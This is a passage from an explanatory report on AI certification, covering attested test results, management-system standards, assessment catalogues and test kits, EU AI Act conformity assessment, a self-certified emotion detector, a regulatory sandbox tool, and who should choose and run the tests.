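Signing a test result is cheap. In experiments with six small models, it added at most 0.35 percent to the time the test took. Signing every answer added between 40 and about 4,000 percent, because a hardware signature takes around 30 milliseconds and the smallest model needed less than one millisecond per answer. Using the hardware once to vouch for an ordinary software key, and then signing answers with that key, reduced the extra time to between 17 and 117 percent. (The paper prints these figures as 0.17 to 1.17 percent, but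 they are ratios.)

Even those percentages would probably be lower in a real service. The experiment reloaded and rehashed the whole model for every answer, but a service would load and hash it once. For a chatbot that takes ten seconds to reply, a delay of 30 milliseconds adds only 0.3 percent to the response time.

A bigger uncertainty is how well the method works for large models. The largest in the experiments had 14.7 million parameters and ran on an ordinary processor. The percentages also compare signing with the same work inside the sealed region, so they leave out the region's own overhead. Duddu and colleagues plan to use the secure modes of some newer graphics processors, such as NVIDIA's H100. The signing keys also have to stay secret, but researchers have extracted such keys from Intel chips.

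A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids relying on the chip. The maker publishes a code that commits it to one particular model, then a mathematical proof that this model produced the stated answers on the test. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, but creating it takes a lot of computation. Duddu and colleagues cite a proof of training that took 72 seconds for a single pass through 262,144 records, even though the model was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds. They consider proofs of training for neural networks an open problem because of the computation required. Proving a test score also takes a lot of computation for a large network, because the proof must cover the model's calculation for every question. For now, secure hardware is more practical for most models, and proofs make sense mainly for small models whose owners or customers do not trust any chip maker.

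Neither method checks whether the test was any good. A maker could have 27 variants tested, receive 27 valid signatures and publish only one. A mandatory public register of every signed run would prevent this. A signed score also doesn't show whether the test questions were in the model's training data. LAMINATOR can sign the output of any Python program, so in principle it could run one that compares the training data with the test and reports the overlap, but the certifier would have to ask for this.

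Duddu and colleagues write that attestation "guarantees the computations done, not their correctness". For example, Tramèr and colleagues audited a backpropagation clipping program whose privacy claim was false, and attestation hardware would still have put a valid signature on that claim.

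## Who certifies AI systems today, and how much of it is testing?

Secure hardware can prove that a test ran, but someone still has to choose the test and decide what counts as a pass. Most organizations that certify AI do little of either. They mainly examine how a company works or what it has written about its system, and only a few schemes involve running the system.

### Certificates for organizations

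ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organization uses to control its AI work. An auditor checks whether the organization has these and follows them. The certificate does not cover any particular model, so a company can hold one and still sell a classifier that is often wrong.

Checking an organization's routines has one advantage over testing its models. A test result applies only to the version tested, while a good retesting routine also covers later versions. But a good development process is seldom enough evidence that the product is reliable, as Littlewood and Strigini argued for ordinary software.

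BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared ISO/IEC 42001 with the quality management system that the EU's AI Act requires of makers of high-risk systems. It found that ISO/IEC 42001 has only process-level requirements for design and testing, with controls that the organization can select itself, and no requirements for reporting serious incidents or dealing with authorities. A new European standard, EN 18286, fills those gaps. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it is a standard for organizations, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard in support of the Act.

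### Questionnaires with some testing

The AI assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German network of research institutes, is a detailed questionnaire for assessing individual systems. It covers six subjects: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. An assessor uses documents and measurements as evidence to argue that the system is trustworthy. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald applied the catalogue in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) and found that, in practice, most of the evidence is documentation.

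Researchers at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) are developing a Swiss scheme with CertX, a certification company, that is meant to add more testing. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe how the team drew objectives from 38 laws, standards and guidelines, then listed ways to meet each one. Some of these concern processes or documents. Others are technical methods, and the team selected 95 of them. The reliability methods include measuring accuracy under increasing noise and checking calibration.

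The scheme has 139 objectives and 260 ways of meeting them, but its coverage is uneven. Human oversight has 62 objectives and safety has two, while those for fairness and data privacy are still to come. An objective that sounds like a test may not require one. For example, an applicant meets the objective of defining performance metrics by choosing metrics, stating the expected performance and justifying the choice, without having to show how well the system performed.

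The 95 methods also need testing. Denzel, Brunner and colleagues concede in *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, an earlier account of the scheme, that little is known about how well such methods suit real products, because researchers usually try them on idealized data.

### Kits that run tests

Two public test kits come closer to a certification suite. Singapore's AI Verify combines automated tests with checks on how a company governs its AI, lets the user choose the tests and writes a report. COMPL-AI, which Guldimann and colleagues released in 2024, tests only language models. They turned the AI Act's obligations into 18 technical requirements and matched them to 27 benchmarks. Unlike AILuminate's secret prompts, the whole suite is open source, so anyone can run it and any maker can practise on it. Its link to the law is the developers' own interpretation, so a good score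 has no legal force.

AI Verify and COMPL-AI measure how a system behaves, but running them is not certification unless someone vouches for the result. Schemes with an established certifier mostly inspect something other than behavior.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares ten governance instruments, ranging from laws to benchmarks and labels. It scores each instrument "strong", "partial" or "none" on seven dimensions (the text mentions eight), based on the published documents. The table shows four of the dimensions for seven of the instruments.

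| Instrument | Measurement | Assurance | Impact | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | partial | strong | none | none |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | partial | strong | partial | partial |
| UNESCO's recommendation and assessment tools | strong | partial | partial | none |
| HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark | strong | partial | none | none |
| IEEE CertifAIEd, a certification programme | strong | strong | partial | partial |
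| Digital Trust Label | strong | strong | partial | strong |
| Company toolkits, such as Microsoft's | strong | none | partial | none |

Papakonstantinou and colleagues found that the ten instruments were strong on process and risk management. None requires evidence that a system benefits anyone, and only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss certificate for digital services, gives buyers a strong signal.

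The scores are a poor guide to how much testing is done. UNESCO's assessment tools, a benchmark that runs language models, and the Digital Trust Label all get "strong" for measurement, though the label does not measure how often an AI system is right. The category seems to cover any structured way of assessing something. The choice of dimensions also suits the paper's conclusion that the world needs a new independent certificate based on outcomes. The finding about benefits is still fair, and it applies equally to a care label, which can show that a classifier is fast and accurate but not that using it benefits anyone.

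### Who assesses what under the EU AI Act

*Conformity assessment* is the formal procedure that shows a product meets the requirements of a law or standard. Under the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system needs one before putting it on the market. Where the Act requires an outside assessor, this is usually a *notified body*, an organization that a national authority has approved for the job.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
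|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, including emotion recognition | The maker, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or official substitutes for them; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other stand-alone uses, such as hiring, education and access to essential services | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that already have EU safety laws | Whoever the product's own law names, often an outside body | 2 August 2028 |

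The middle column follows Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024. The dates are newer and come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley, less than a week before the rules for stand-alone systems would have applied.

For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the maker is the only assessor. It checks its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation and signs a declaration. The 2024 text also requires the maker to test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but the maker chooses them.

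In the EU's procedure, a notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation, and it can ask for more evidence. Under the 2024 text, it must run its own tests only if the maker's are unsatisfactory. It can get access to the trained model only after other reasonable means of checking have failed.

### The missing standards

A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal as a way to meet a particular law. A maker that follows one gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities assume the system meets the matching legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that standards matter so much for AI because the Act states goals, such as an appropriate level of accuracy. Without standards, every maker has to invent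 its own proof and every assessor has to judge it from scratch.

The standards are very late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both deadlines. By October 2026 there was one harmonised standard, EN 18286, which Digital Policy Alert lists as applicable from 14 October. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (late November 2026) adds a complaint about how open the process is.

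Because EN 18286 covers quality management, following it creates no presumption that a system is accurate or robust. Following it also doesn't exempt makers of biometric systems from assessment by an outside body, since that exemption depends on standards for the system itself. Those standards may still arrive before December 2027.

The general AI standards may contain few pass thresholds when they are published. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general standard can specify how to test but not how good a result must be, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose general test methods with separate thresholds for each sector. This is sensible, but it means writing many more standards when the general ones are already overdue. Until they are written, testers can use a certification suite to measure a high-risk system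 but have no official thresholds for judging the results.

### Self-certifying an emotion detector

Autischer and colleagues filled this gap themselves for their own system, which is part of an art installation called RIOT. A webcam films a viewer's face, a small neural network classifies it as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise, and a film changes in response. The software was no longer maintained, so they rebuilt the network, assessed it with the Fraunhofer catalogue, improved it and assessed it again.

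| | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 1,700 | over 300,000 |
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

*Entropy* measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities. With four emotions, its maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39. The original network's entropy was close to that maximum, which means it gave all four emotions almost the same probability every time. The documents the team started from reported accuracy but not confidence, so only testing revealed this. The catalogue's questions about fairness also revealed that the original data had no labels for age, race or gender. The team added estimated labels and more pictures, then measured accuracy for each group.

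The exercise clearly led to a better network, although the rise in accuracy is hard to measure because the improved version was tested on a different mix of pictures. The evidence that it is more reliable is weaker than it looks. The original was trained to get the proportions of its outputs right, regardless of their size, so multiplying every output by a constant could have raised its confidence without changing any of its answers. The improved version may instead be overconfident. If 78.7 percent is its average confidence over all test pictures, it is overconfident by about ten percentage points, which would worsen its result on a calibration check.

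The improved version passed on both subjects the team assessed, reliability and fairness. Its accuracy was above the 60 percent minimum, for which the paper gives no reason. Accuracy on blurred pictures was below the minimum, at 54.9 percent, but the team judged this acceptable because the installation can control blur. The gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served racial groups was 7.85 percentage points, which the team called acceptable without stating a limit. Accuracy was 45.6 percent for people aged 70 or over and more than 68 percent for younger people. The team did not correct this gap because they could not find more training pictures and older people were not the main audience.

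Each of these decisions is defensible, and the team reported the weak results openly. But the same three people improved the network, chose two of the catalogue's six subjects and decided which shortfalls to excuse. An outside assessor with the same measurements could easily have refused to pass the network on fairness.

Autischer and colleagues say their result does not amount to legal compliance, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard. The Act also treats emotion recognition as biometrics, so once the rules apply, a maker could not self-assess the system without harmonised standards for it.

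### A test bench for regulators

A *regulatory sandbox* is a supervised setting in which a company can try out a system with a regulator's help before selling it. Every EU country must have one for AI by August 2027. Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, present open-source software for the testing part, and it is probably the nearest thing to an automated certification suite in public hands. It works in four steps:

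1. The user answers questions about the system, and a language model turns the answers into a standard profile, which the user can correct.
2. A technical tester consults the maker and picks tests from a catalogue. The regulator can insist on a minimum set.
3. The software runs the tests and stores the results in one common format, whichever tool produced them.
4. It writes reports for different readers, which the regulator can attach to its official report on the sandbox.

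The catalogue has ten working plug-ins. Some test language models for properties such as bias or resistance to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules. Others test ordinary classifiers and predictors. Buscemi and colleagues derived 11 requirements for such software from the Act, talks with regulators and their own testing work. The first is that every assessment must suit the system and its sector, which rules out a fixed set of tests.

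Unlike the sandbox software, COMPL-AI uses a fixed list of tests, which makes models comparable but fits only language models. The sandbox software can suit many kinds of system, but its reports may not all cover the same tests. It also does not issue a grade. In its first pilot, technical, legal and subject experts interpreted the same results differently, and the developers leave that judgement to people.

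The pilot tested an Italian start-up's chatbot, which helps companies write the privacy assessments that EU data protection law requires. A set of hostile prompts showed that the chatbot was vulnerable. The start-up added safeguards, and the chatbot did better when tested again with the same prompts. A sandbox is meant to help find and fix such faults before release, but the paper gives no figures for either run. Fresh prompts would also have given better evidence, because reusing the same test after a fix shows only that the chatbot now resists those attacks.

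The pilot also used only part of the software. The testers ran both sets of tests outside it and imported the results, and the tamper-evident log meant to protect the evidence recorded nothing. Steps 1 and 3 of the process therefore still need a full trial. However, the code is public, unlike the code for the original care label suite, which never was.

### Should makers test their own systems?

Makers already have the computers, the data and people who know the system, so they can test cheaply and rerun a suite after every change. They also have full access to the system, which makes some tests far more powerful, as it did in the privacy audits by Nasr and colleagues. Denzel and colleagues report that many companies will not use outside facilities for fear of losing control of their data, so the Swiss team built its test software to run on a company's own machines.

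The argument for outside assessment is that makers have a reason to make their systems look good and many honest-looking ways to do it. Buscemi and colleagues point out that a maker who influences the choice of tests can get a favourable assessment by leaving some out, without misreporting anything. Their software records which tests the tester selected, so a regulator can see which are missing, but not whether the system would have done badly on them.

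An outside tester has a reason to be lenient if the maker chooses and pays it, because clients it fails may move to a more lenient rival. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues ran a field experiment published in 2013. Factories normally picked and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule alone.

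Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to have no conflict of interest with the AI industry, to publish their methods and to undergo regular checks that different certifiers reach the same verdict. To keep costs down, they would have certifiers verify evidence that companies already produce, such as safety evaluations and incident records, instead of running new tests. Companies would therefore still decide which experiments to run.

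Who chooses the tests and pass marks probably matters more than who runs the tests. An outside body could choose both and require the maker to report every result. The maker could then run the suite on its own premises, with signed results to prevent tampering. This would keep most of the advantages of self-testing, but it would still need outsiders who can invent new attacks, because a fixed suite finds only the faults its designers thought of.

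### A certificate for the model or the application?

A certifier also has to decide what the tested system includes. A model is one part of an *application*, which also includes the software around it, its data sources and often the people who act on its output.

In *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (2023), Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues argue that certification should cover the application's behavior, because that is what users encounter. They define a certification by the property claimed, the thing certified and the procedure for collecting evidence. For machine learning, they propose specifying these elements separately for the training data, the training process and the model in operation. Their example is a malware detector that should keep working when attackers disguise their programs.

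| What they examined | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No samples planted by an attacker | Passed |
| Training process | Uses two particular techniques that strengthen a model | Failed: it used neither |
| Model in operation | Detects over 95 percent of disguised malware | Failed: it detected none |

The third check alone would have been enough to refuse a certificate. Anisetti and colleagues defend the other two on the grounds that the missing techniques help explain the failure, and that explanation is useful to the developer. The two checks are less convincing as requirements, because a detector could use both techniques and still miss disguised malware, or resist it by some other method.

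The example also does not meet the paper's own goal, because all three checks concern the detector's model and how it was made. Anisetti and colleagues note that a full assessment should also check whether the performance readings that reach the detector are genuine, but they leave certifying connected components to future work.

Other cases more strongly support certifying applications. Bisconti and Galisai describe a model that predicts when equipment will break. The danger depends largely on how operators read its warnings, and they may learn to ignore it after false alarms. In the sandbox pilot, the start-up made its chatbot safer by adding safeguards, and a certificate for the underlying language model alone might not have reflected that improvement. An application can also hide a model's weakness. Anisetti and colleagues describe a membership inference attack that needs the model's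 probabilities and fails when the application shows only the final label. That protection is unreliable, though, because Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed in 2021 that membership inference can work from labels alone.

Certifying models has practical advantages over certifying the applications that use them. Thousands of applications may use the same model, and testing it thoroughly once costs far less than testing each application separately. A model is also a specific file that a buyer can identify by its hash, while an application may change every week.

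The certificate a buyer needs depends on the property. If a model's training satisfied differential privacy, the guarantee for the training data holds in every application, because nothing done to the model's output afterwards can weaken it. Memory use stays the same in any application that runs the model on the same set-up with inputs of the same size. Accuracy carries over only if the inputs are similar to those tested, and a robustness certificate may not hold in an application that shrinks or compresses pictures before classifying them. The emotion detector's tests used collections of face photographs, but certifying the installation would have required tests with its own webcam, lighting and visitors.
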